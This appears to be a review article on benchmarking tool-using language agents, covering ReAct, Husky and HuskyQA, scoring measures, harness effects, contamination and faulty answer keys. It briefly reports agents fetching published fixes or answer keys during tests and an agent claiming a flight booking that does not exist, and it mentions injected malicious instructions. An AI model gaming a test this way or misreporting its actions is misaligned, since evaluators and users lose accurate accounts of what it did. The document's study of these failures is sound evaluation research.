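# Testing tool-using language agents on reasoning that mixes calculation, tables and search

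## Language agents, tools and single-model scores

A language model is a program that reads a passage and repeatedly adds a likely next piece of text until it has written an answer. A language agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing steps, calling outside tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a database, and reading the results before it continues. Developers build agents because a model on its own can draw only on its training and its prompt. It cannot look up last quarter's revenue, and it may make mistakes in long arithmetic. Tools help with both problems but also introduce new ways to fail, and a benchmark that reports one number per system rarely shows which part of the system was responsible for the result.

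For years, researchers mostly tested models alone, without tools. The model reads a question and answers it, often after writing out its reasoning step by step, which is called chain-of-thought (CoT). Its single-model score is the share of questions it gets right. An agent score is the share of tasks that a model solves together with its tools and the software around it. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a model alone as making one pass over a fixed input, and an agent as taking many steps with feedback.

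### The reason-act-observe loop

A tool call is a request that the model writes for an outside program, consisting of a tool name and arguments, such as "search" and "High Plains". In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) formally describe an agent that, at each step, either picks a pair (d, u), where d is a tool and u its arguments, or finishes with an answer y. Each call returns feedback f. The trajectory is the full record of calls, feedback and final answer, along with any reasoning the model wrote in between.

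The model only writes text, so other software, called the harness, has to run its tool calls. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness as the software that determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. On this definition, an agent is a model together with its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that scoring an agent therefore means scoring both together.

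The best-known version of the loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM-540B model a deliberately weak Wikipedia interface. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or similar titles if the page doesn't exist. "Lookup" finds the next sentence that contains a given string. "Finish" submits the answer. The model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation, and learns the pattern from six worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

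In one of those examples, the agent must find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In its first thought, the agent plans to find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. It searches for the orogeny and gets a general description that doesn't mention an eastern sector. It notes this in its next thought and looks up "eastern sector", which leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two regions, so the agent searches again, specifying the United States. That page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent answers "1,800 to 7,000 ft".

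Thoughts don't change the outside world, but they add text that later steps can use. Removing them lowered the full loop's score from 27.4% to 25.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages. The same model scored higher, at 29.4%, using CoT without tools. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, the loop scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for CoT.

Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA trajectories. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the CoT failures they read and none of the agent's. Of the agent's failures, 47% came from bad reasoning, which included repeating the same step endlessly, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, a problem that a model answering alone cannot have because it never searches.

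### Four kinds of question

Benchmarks for language agents draw on four kinds of reasoning, the same four that the test tasks of the open-source agent Husky cover.

- **Numerical.** A warehouse ships 14 pallets of 36 boxes, and 29 boxes arrive damaged. How many arrive intact? The answer is 14 × 36 − 29 = 475. Everything needed is in the question.
- **Tabular.** A company's accounts list revenue of $480 million and operating income of $72 million. What was the operating margin? The division (15%) is easy. The risk lies in taking a figure from the wrong row, year or unit.
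- **Knowledge.** The Colorado question belongs here. It has two hops, meaning steps whose result the next step needs: first the High Plains, then their elevation.
- **Mixed.** How many years before *First for Women* did *Arthur's Magazine* begin? An agent has to find two dates, 1844 and 1989, and subtract to get 145. Questions of this kind need at least two sorts of tool, here search and calculation.

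An agent can fail a question that combines calculation, tables and search even when each step is easy, because it can make mistakes when passing information from one step to the next. For example, it may find the right dates but pass the wrong one to the calculator.

### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Accuracy is the share of questions marked right, and so it depends on who or what does the marking. The cheapest marker compares strings. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, set the pattern with two measures that both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the formula as

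F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference is "1,800 to 7,000 ft", as in the Colorado question. Four possible answers then score as follows.

| Answer | Careful human reader | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 to 7,000 ft | right | 1 | 1.00 |
| from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft | right | 0 | 0.80 |
| 550 to 2,130 m | right | 0 | 0.25 |
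| 1,800 to 9,000 ft | wrong | 0 | 0.75 |

F1 is a poor measure of numerical answers. The wrong elevation scores three times as high as the correct one given in metres. Exact match is too strict, even for human answers, which scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on *SQuAD*. Most of the mismatches came from people including or leaving out inessential words.

Of the failures that Yao and colleagues read, 29% of the agent's and 28% of CoT's were correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. If those samples are representative, exact-match scoring lowered each method's score by about 20 points, ten times the gap between the two methods.

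Many current benchmarks therefore use a second language model to check whether two answers mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes such an "equality checker". Anthropic advises that model graders handle freely worded answers better, but vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgement.

### Three comparisons under one name

The claim that agents beat single models can mean three different things. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) gives numbers for all three. The researchers tested two OpenAI models on 15 benchmarks, including the text questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that requires outside actions. All the agents below used the researchers' own toolbox, with a subset of tools picked for each task. Scores are percentages from April 2026.

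| Setting | Average of 15 benchmarks | GAIA (text) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, no tools | 42.16 | 5.51 |
| gpt-4o-mini, ReAct | 58.22 | 28.50 |
| gpt-5-mini, no tools | 73.49 | 21.41 |
| gpt-5-mini, ReAct | 78.08 | 55.91 |
| gpt-5-mini, OctoTools harness | 75.83 | 53.54 |
| gpt-5-mini, MultiAgent harness | 75.15 | 66.14 |

**Running the same model with and without tools** is the cleanest test of what tools add. Under ReAct, tools raised gpt-5-mini's score by under 5 points on average and by more than 34 on GAIA, but its score on the science benchmarks fell slightly. The choice of tools also matters. In the OctoTools harness with an older set of 13 tools, gpt-5-mini scored only 71.10, which is lower than its score without tools. This comparison always gives a net figure, so a gain of 5 points could mean that tools corrected 5 answers per hundred and spoiled none, or that they corrected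 15 and spoiled 10.

A gain also doesn't prove that the tools' information caused it, since tools change the prompt too. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a good control for this, in a task where agents find the code that a bug report concerns. The researchers kept the tools but made them return random output. Two small models then scored lower than they had with plain text search, so the mere presence of tools had not caused the gain.

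Comparing a small model with tools to a larger or stronger model without them helps buyers judge whether tools can substitute for a better model. In Dang and colleagues' results, gpt-4o-mini with ReAct scored 15 points lower on average than gpt-5-mini without tools, but beat it on GAIA. In the bug-report study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the full tools scored 0.214, while a 32-billion-parameter one with only text search scored 0.289. Because both the model and the tools change, such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

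Running one model in different harnesses tests how much of its score depends on the surrounding software. gpt-5-mini got its best average with ReAct but its best GAIA score with MultiAgent, so even within one study no single harness was best.

Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is public. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness differed by at most 4.9 percentage points.

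In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production harnesses on software repair, then repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the hardest 45 tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best, but some pairings of model and harness did matter. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points higher than one of them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

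Other work from 2026 gives conflicting results on whether the harness affects model rankings. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Liu and Han report the same order for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in all three harness settings, which differed mostly in how stable the runs were. Their design is stronger because it measures stability across runs, and a gap between two single runs may be noise. But the three harnesses they compared were mature products, and a badly built one could still lower a model's score much more.

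### Good scores that conceal failures

A high score can coexist with failure in at least four ways.

If test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model can answer from memory instead of reasoning. Running the model without tools is an easy way to check for this. In the bug-report study, the researchers gave models the text of the report but no access to the code, and flagged any model that still reached more than half the accuracy it had with text search. They flagged four Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

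Agents can also find the answer key online. In 71% of Liu and Han's early DeepSeek and Qwen trials, the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they threw out those early runs. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them in April 2026. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test and marked answers wrong when a transcript check confirmed they came from such a source.

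Another ReAct example mentions a musician who wrote a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom the character's creator named him after. One page about Milhouse gives the answer, Richard Nixon, so the musician is irrelevant and the question needs only one hop, not the two it seems to require. Questions that mix search and calculation can also need fewer steps than they seem to. If an encyclopedia lists a city's population density, the agent doesn't have to look up the population and area and divide. It then gets credit for combining tools when it only searched.

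Exact match scores only the final answer, so it gave full credit to correct HotpotQA answers that rested on invented facts or reasoning. Among the correct answers that Yao and colleagues read, this was true of 14% from CoT and 6% from the agent. With access to Wikipedia, correct answers were therefore more often grounded, meaning supported by the tool results, even though the exact-match score fell. For agents that act as well as answer, Anthropic recommends checking the outcome itself, because an agent may report a booked flight when the database holds no reservation.

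**Average scores hid inconsistent runs.** An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each try succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of tries, here three. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions in November 2026. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. In the same month, *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave agents 161 tasks on scientific images, three times each. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them. Models that had solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed in how consistently they solved them.

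### A synthesis of 27 papers

The widest attempt so far to put such failures in order is a review from July 2026. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, gathered 27 papers from 2023 to 2026 that cover 19 benchmarks. They listed more than sixty named types of error and grouped them into six clusters:

- wrong tool calls and wrong arguments;
- plans that break constraints;
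- decline over long tasks;
- poor coordination between agents;
- safety and security failures;
- faulty measurement.

The starkest result is in travel planning, where GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan in 0.6% of cases, though it met individual constraints far more often. The reviewers link this pattern to the "compositionality gap" between solving the parts of a problem and solving the whole. They also cite a re-analysis that corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests, which lowered one coding agent's success rate from about 12.5% to about 4%.

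Models have become good at choosing a single tool for a single request, and coding agents have improved on narrow, well-specified tasks, even after scores are corrected for bad tests. Agents' success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, compared with about 78% for people. Safety training has made agents less likely to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read.

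Albayaydh and colleagues call their work a narrative synthesis. They followed no pre-registered protocol, reran none of the experiments, and accept that another team might draw the six clusters differently. They included papers that analysed errors, proposed failure taxonomies or audited benchmarks, and excluded papers that reported only an accuracy figure, so their review can show which failures recur, but not how common they are. Several of its most striking figures, including the 0.6%, are for models that were already old by 2026.

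## Question sets for numbers, tables and facts

Early tests of language agents mostly reused question sets that researchers had written for models working alone. In *HUSKY* (June 2024), Kim, Paranjape and colleagues ran six agents, including their own agent, Husky, on eleven such sets. The models are now out of date, but researchers still use several of the sets, and the results show how hard it is to tell what tools add.

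### What the questions ask

- **Numerical.** GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH of high-school competition problems. DeepMind Mathematics covers exercises such as algebra, calculus and long multiplication. MathQA has word problems about profit, geometry, physics and probability.
- **Tabular.** TabMWP asks maths word problems about a small table. FinQA asks for calculations from the tables and text of company annual reports. TAT-QA also uses financial reports, but the answer may be a phrase, several phrases, a calculated number or a count. MultimodalQA has questions that link a table to a passage of text.
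- **Knowledge.** HotpotQA asks multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, and Bamboogle questions take several Google searches. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that don't name the facts they depend on, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

Answers in the financial sets are particularly hard to mark. A TAT-QA answer needs a scale as well as a number, and *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) explains that "millions" may appear only in a table header, while "percent" may be implied only by the question. Kim and colleagues marked FinQA by exact match, but *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) accepts 0.979 where the reference answer is 0.98. FinQA scores from different papers therefore often can't be compared.

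### How Husky works

Husky has one model that plans and several that carry out the steps. The planner, called the action generator, reads the question x and the history h of earlier steps. It then writes the next step s and picks one of four tools t: code, maths, search or common sense. Each tool has an expert model, which works on that step and leads to an output o. For step i,

(sᵢ, tᵢ) = A(x, hᵢ₋₁), and then oᵢ = M(x, hᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),

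where A is the action generator and M is the expert for tool tᵢ, together with any program it needs. Husky adds the step and its output to the history and repeats, for at most ten rounds, until the action generator finds the answer there.

The code expert writes Python and the search expert writes a Google query. Ordinary software runs them, and another model rewrites the result as a sentence. The maths and common-sense experts write their answers directly. For the earlier question about two magazines, Husky would search for each date and then write code to subtract them.

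To train Husky, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions and kept those with correct answers, about 35,000 of 51,000. Five of the eleven sets supplied training questions: GSM8K, MATH, TabMWP, FinQA and StrategyQA.

Kim and colleagues replaced the five rival agents' usual tools with Husky's, so when ReAct called a calculator, Husky's code expert did the calculation. Differences between the agents' scores therefore reflect their planning and choice of tools rather than the quality of the tools. In this comparison, the version of Husky with a 7-billion-parameter action generator beat all five rivals on all eleven sets, though by only 1.2 points on TAT-QA.

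### Tools helped with maths and hurt on tables

Kim and colleagues also ran Tulu-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, alone with CoT and as a ReAct agent. Scores are percentages. All the tabular sets, Bamboogle and HotpotQA are scored by exact match. The GPT-4 scores for GSM8K and MATH come from an earlier paper.

| Question set | Tulu-2-7B, no tools | Tulu-2-7B, ReAct | Husky (7B) | GPT-4, no tools |
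|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.8 | 55.4 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 3.1 | 21.0 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 10.8 | 27.8 | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| MathQA | 5.2 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| TabMWP | 48.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 96.2 |
| FinQA | 8.7 | 7.6 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| TAT-QA | 19.9 | 15.0 | 42.2 | 73.1 |
| MultimodalQA | 39.8 | 34.0 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
| Bamboogle | 28.0 | 37.6 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| HotpotQA | 20.5 | 24.4 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
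| StrategyQA | 68.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 71.0 |

ReAct raised Tulu-2's score on seven sets and lowered it on four. Some of the losses could be due to chance, since the drop was about a dozen questions on FinQA and 18 out of 300 on StrategyQA. But scores fell on three of the four tabular sets, which suggests a common cause.

A likely reason for the lower scores with tools is that the tools don't help agents pick the right figures. The table is already in the prompt, so search adds little, and every extra step is another chance to copy the wrong number. The loss isn't inevitable, since Husky's trained planner scored much higher with the same tools.

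### The maths gain was partly borrowed

The maths tool in this study is DeepSeekMath, a language model trained specially for mathematics. The ReAct agent was therefore passing steps to a model far better at maths than Tulu-2, so the rise from 28.8% to 55.4% on GSM8K doesn't measure what Tulu-2 gains from a calculator.

Kim and colleagues tested how much the experts matter by swapping them and leaving the rest of Husky unchanged. With the general-purpose Llama-3-8B as the maths expert, Husky's GSM8K score fell from 77.9% to 67.7%. With Tulu-2, its GSM8K score fell to 49.3% and its MathQA score fell from 49.1% to 17.6%. They made the swap only in Husky, so we can't tell exactly how much of ReAct's gain came from the experts.

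The code expert matters as much for some table questions. With the weaker CodeTulu-7B in that role, Husky's score fell from 77.6% to 42.6% on TabMWP and from 20.8% to 6.9% on FinQA. Both reduced scores are below what Tulu-2 scored without tools.

DeepSeekMath on its own, using CoT, scored 83.2% on GSM8K, higher than any agent that used it as a tool, including the best version of Husky (79.9%). On MATH, it also scored slightly higher than the 7B version of Husky. Kim and colleagues suspect that DeepSeekMath was trained heavily on the training questions of both sets, with solutions written as CoT. If so, asking it for one step at a time would depart from the format most familiar from its training.

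The two maths sets that Husky's training left out gave the opposite result. Kim and colleagues divided them into ten subtasks, and stepwise execution beat DeepSeekMath's CoT on eight. They conclude that breaking a problem into steps often helps with unfamiliar questions.

Husky's advantage was mostly on exercises that suit a code interpreter. The count of eight wins uses the best of three Husky versions on each subtask, and the 7B version alone wins six, including all five DeepMind Mathematics subtasks. The largest gain was in multiplication and division, from 64.1% to 86.8%, where Python gives exact results. On MathQA, CoT averaged 52.5% across the five subtasks, higher than every version of Husky. The experiment can't separate the effect of working in steps from the effect of running code.

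### One kind of tool is usually enough

GSM8K questions include every number needed, so the only useful tool is one that calculates. FinQA questions also come with the table they need. HotpotQA questions require search but seldom arithmetic. An agent can do well on all three without using a search result in a calculation.

Kim and colleagues say that many of these sets require only one type of tool. This is one reason they built HuskyQA, whose questions require both search and calculation.

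### Remembered answers favour the single model

GPT-4 without tools beat the 7B version of Husky on eight of the eleven sets. GPT-4 was a much more capable model, but Kim and colleagues also name contamination as a possible reason for such results. A model can give a memorized answer at once, while an agent has to plan, call tools and read the results, and can make mistakes at each step.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched huge collections of web text for benchmark questions and traced how they got there. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from the internet. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had reused GSM8K questions, and blogs and papers had included questions from other sets as examples. Most of the contaminated entries contained both the question and the answer word for word.

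*GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on factual questions in May 2026, without documents or search. The model matched the reference answer on 39.5% of HotpotQA questions, a higher score than Husky's with Google search two years earlier, though on a different sample. One round of document retrieval raised Gemini's score to 57.2%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set, the same retrieval lowered its score from 39.6% to 36.1%.

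*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a more direct test of what happens to remembered answers when an agent searches. The test uses a version of BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, that has a fixed library of documents. Six models first answered without tools. The researchers then removed every document that supported the correct answer and had the models search the library. The average share of questions a model got right in at least one of four attempts (pass@4) fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with search. For MiniMax M2.5, it fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

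The models had therefore given up many answers they could produce from memory. This is only partly a fault, because a careful user may prefer an agent that drops a guess it can't support. But it means that a benchmark full of well-known facts favors a model answering without tools, and that an agent loses this advantage when its search goes badly.

### High scores and wrong answer keys

By 2025 the maths sets in particular had become too easy to separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its apparent ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than the noise. They measure this with an index S, where

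R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE and S = exp(−R²).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means noise could explain the whole gap. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

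The exact index depends heavily on how the questions are counted. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Counting all 500 questions in the usual way would cut the index for MATH-500 to about 0.14. In their own check, this change moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different category, although the ranking stayed similar. Still, a set on which five models score above 98% has very little room to show improvement.

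A benchmark's age and number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

A score just below 100% may also reflect mistakes in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models, then checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, when leading models scored about 95% on it. One problem describes ten cow stalls and later refers to twenty. For HotpotQA and two other reading sets, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions, mostly because it was hard to list every acceptable answer. These are minimum figures, since the method misses a faulty question if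 every model agrees with the answer key.

Bad labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the fifteen sets, but they also hid real failures. On most of the sets, no model answered every question correctly even after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the bad questions. GSM8K is therefore a poor test of which leading model is best at maths, but a cleaned version can still show whether a model is reliable on easy problems.

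The financial sets have similar faults. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) rechecked versions of FinQA and TAT-QA that pair each question with a program, and corrected or clarified 14.2% of the FinQA questions and 9.7% of the TAT-QA ones. After these changes, DeepSeek-R1's score on the FinQA version rose from 60.9% to 87.4%, overtaking DeepSeek-V3, which had been slightly ahead.

The corrected questions make up 14.2% of the set, so they could account for at most 14.2 of the 26.5 points R1 gained. At least 12 points must have come from other changes between the two evaluations, such as the new marking rules. This also suggests that GPT-4's 33.0% on FinQA in 2024 is a poor guide to how well it could do the calculations.

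*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors by one system on FinQA and attributed 7% to faulty benchmark questions or answers, 9% to retrieving the wrong facts and the rest to faulty logic. The logic errors include giving a signed difference where the answer key has an absolute one, or a result in a different format, and a human reader might accept some of those answers.

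### Newer sets for tables

Some newer question sets make old table questions harder by requiring the system to find the table itself. DocFinQA, from 2024, pairs 7,437 FinQA questions with the full company reports, which average about 123,000 words according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). *T²-RAGBench* (2025) rewrites questions from FinQA and two related sets so that they make sense without their documents, and a system must first find the right report. Its researchers also recalculated FinQA's answers because some didn't match their formulas.

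Tang and colleagues instead wrote 908 new questions, and rated 238 problems in their full benchmark as hard because they combine several financial formulas. OpenAI's o1 already scored 89.1% on these hard problems in June 2025 when it wrote programs to do the calculations. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.2% to 87.8% when a second model turned its reasoning into code, which suggests that some of its errors were in arithmetic rather than the choice of formula.

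Two question sets from 2026 test whether answers are supported by the right evidence. FinRank gives credit only if the answer is correct and the model cites at least one passage that supports it. Fin-RATE includes comparisons between companies and across years. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both sets in November 2026, alongside FinQA. The best method it tested with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored only 36.3% on FinRank.

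Their paper also describes an error that a calculator can't fix. A draft answer contains two correct figures from a company filing but attaches each to the wrong accounting concept. When the model checks the draft, it confirms that both figures appear in the filing but doesn't correct the mistake. This kind of general self-checking lowered accuracy on FinQA.

Guo and colleagues supplied the evidence in these tests, so a high score would show careful reading but not the ability to find a filing. Newer data-analysis benchmarks go further by giving agents files to work on.

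### Newer sets for multi-hop facts

Jenkins and colleagues say HotpotQA is increasingly seen as nearly solved, yet the best system in their own comparison reached an exact-match score of only 67.8%. Ambiguous questions and strict marking may account for some of the gap. Jenkins and colleagues' stronger objections are that many of the questions can be answered without the intended steps, and that models can already answer many of them from memory.

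They consider MuSiQue a harder test. This 2022 question set links single-hop questions into chains. Gemini 3 Flash got 17.8% on it without documents and 50.5% as part of their agent. They read 50 of the agent's wrong answers. Six came from faults in the question set, such as confusing two people with the same name, and eight from failed retrieval. The other 36 were reasoning errors. In 13 of these the agent had split the question up wrongly, and in 23 it had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

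Newer sets often remove questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, ran three models on all 1,604 candidate questions without the files and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This filter is easy to run, but it can only remove questions that those particular models could answer at the time.

*LiveBrowseComp* avoids the problem for longer by using recent and obscure facts. Each of its 335 questions depends on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. In May 2026 every model tested scored below 2% without tools. With tools, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. Nine of the eleven models scored 27 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 scored only 14 points lower, and moved from last place to the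 middle of the ranking.

People using web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new ones don't seem to be harder in themselves. Most of the drop is plausibly due to agents being unable to recall the answers from training, although people and agents may find different things difficult. This protection against memorized answers will wear off, because later models may have trained on reports of the same events.

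## Questions that need both search and calculation

An agent can do well on most older question sets with only one kind of tool. To test whether agents can combine tools, Kim and colleagues wrote HuskyQA, a set of maths problems that leave out the facts needed for the calculation, and released it in June 2024 with their agent, Husky. They also rewrote questions from two reading-comprehension sets, DROP and IIRC, for the same purpose.

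### Maths problems with missing facts

Kim and colleagues began with 40 topics, such as the areas of US states, company revenues and the melting points of solids. For each topic, GPT-3.5 wrote ten factual questions with numerical answers, and the answers came from Google searches. GPT-4 then wrote a problem for every pair of facts within a topic. Each problem is at middle-school or high-school level and depends on both numbers but states neither. Ten facts make 45 pairs, so the 40 topics produced 1,800 problems.

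Of these, 1,350 were for training Husky and 450 were for testing it. The two groups share no topics, so Husky couldn't learn the test facts from its training questions. Human annotators then checked the test problems and worked out the answers themselves. Only 292 problems were well formed and had an answer that matched the annotators', so more than a third of the automatically written test problems were unusable.

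HuskyQA's training solutions averaged 4.7 actions each, compared with about 3 for GSM8K's school word problems. No other set in Husky's training had a higher average.

### How one error spoils the answer

One example in the paper concerns a map on which 1 inch represents 100 square miles. How much larger is Texas than Washington on this map, in square inches and to the nearest whole number? (A length can't represent an area, so the scale must mean 100 square miles to the square inch.) Husky searches for the area of Texas and finds 268,597 square miles. It searches for Washington and finds 71,362. It then calculates

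(268,597 − 71,362) ÷ 100 = 1,972.35,

and answers 1,972. The table shows how a single mistake changes the result.

| What happens | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is right | (268,597 − 71,362) ÷ 100 | 1,972 |
| The model misremembers one digit of Texas's area | (258,597 − 71,362) ÷ 100 | 1,872 |
| A search for "Washington" returns the city, at about 68 square miles | (268,597 − 68) ÷ 100 | 2,685 |
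| The division is missing | 268,597 − 71,362 | 197,235 |

HuskyQA grades only the final answer, so all three mistakes score zero even though they need different fixes. A search would correct the misremembered area, but the mix-up between the state and the city came from searching. A model can leave out the division whether or not it uses tools.

Some of the test problems don't require a search. In one, a conference invites 40% of US senators and 25% of Mexican senators. A model that has memorized the sizes of the two senates, 100 and 128 members, can calculate the answer, 72, without any tools. The answers to other problems are probably out of date. One asks how many years a football club would need to save to buy Lionel Messi and Kevin De Bruyne, but gives no year for the prices. Anyone rerunning HuskyQA today would first have to update answers like this one.

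### DROP and IIRC without their passages

DROP and IIRC questions originally came with a Wikipedia passage. DROP questions require operations such as counting or subtracting numbers in the passage, while IIRC questions need some information that the passage leaves out. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the questions to make sense without the passage, and tested systems on 200 from each set.

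GPT-3.5 added the team names and one detail to DROP questions about American football to identify the game. For example, "Who scored the first touchdown of the game?" became a question about the game between the Oakland Raiders and the Houston Texans in which Sebastian Janikowski kicked field goals of 33 and 30 yards.

A rewritten question can be a good test of combined tool use. One such question is how much longer Marcedes Lewis's longest touchdown was than his shortest in a game between Dallas and Jacksonville. In the sample solution, the agent searches for the date of the game, then for the list of scores, which shows touchdowns of 42 and 9 yards. It then runs code to subtract 9 from 42 and gets 33.

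But the question about the first touchdown needs no arithmetic, and some rewritten questions make little sense. An IIRC example asks how many more wins the 1961 world champion had than the 1963 champion "in the 1965 New Zealand Grand Prix", a single race that neither man won. Kim and colleagues describe human checks of HuskyQA but not of these two sets.

### The scores from 2024

Kim and colleagues compared Husky with two other agents that used the same tools, and with four OpenAI models that answered using chain-of-thought reasoning. The two agents were ReAct, running on Tulu-2-7B, and Lumos, an open-source agent trained to plan and use tools. Scores are percentages, calculated by exact match for DROP and IIRC.

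| System | Tools | HuskyQA | Rewritten DROP | Rewritten IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (Tulu-2-7B) | yes | 7.2 | 15.0 | 25.5 |
| Lumos | yes | 9.6 | 21.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 15.1 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | no | 20.2 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | no | 25.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 26.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 |
| Husky, 7B planner | yes | 20.9 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
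| Husky, 8B planner | yes | 20.9 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Husky, 13B planner | yes | 25.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

Both planning and calculation affected the agents' scores. ReAct had the same tools as Husky but a planner with no special training, and it solved a third as many HuskyQA problems as the 7B version of Husky. When Kim and colleagues replaced that version's maths expert with Tulu-2, Husky solved 20 fewer problems, and its score fell from 20.9% to 14.0%.

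The Husky paper didn't test a better search tool, although Husky's was very basic. It returned only Google's answer box or, if there was none, the title and snippet of the top result.

### A gap in frontier models?

The OpenAI models had no tools in these tests, so they had to recall every fact and do the arithmetic in text. Their low scores could therefore reflect missing facts rather than an inability to use search and calculation together. For this reason, the scores don't establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the tests show gaps in frontier models' mixed-tool reasoning. Even without tools, GPT-4o scored highest on two of the three sets.

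Husky also had the advantage of training on the 1,350 other HuskyQA problems and on about 6,000 solutions to rewritten DROP and IIRC questions. Kim and colleagues reasonably see its HuskyQA score as evidence that it can apply what it learned to new topics, but the test problems still had a familiar form. Husky's search tool also worked much like the searches that supplied the facts for HuskyQA. Where sources disagree about a figure, such as a country's population, Husky was therefore more likely than a model working from memory to find the figure used in the answer key, though the human checks may have reduced this advantage.

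The differences are also small. One percentage point on 292 problems is about three problems, so GPT-4o's lead over the best version of Husky comes down to 76 correct answers against 73. The standard error of a score near 25% is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 292) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. A repeat with new problems of the same kind could easily reverse the order. On the rewritten IIRC questions, Husky's best lead over GPT-4o was five questions out of 200.

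Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with search and a code interpreter on the same 292 problems. They tested Tulu-2 without tools on the eleven other sets but not on HuskyQA, so no model in the HuskyQA results has scores both with and without tools. Nobody seems to have published a later run of HuskyQA with current models and tools.

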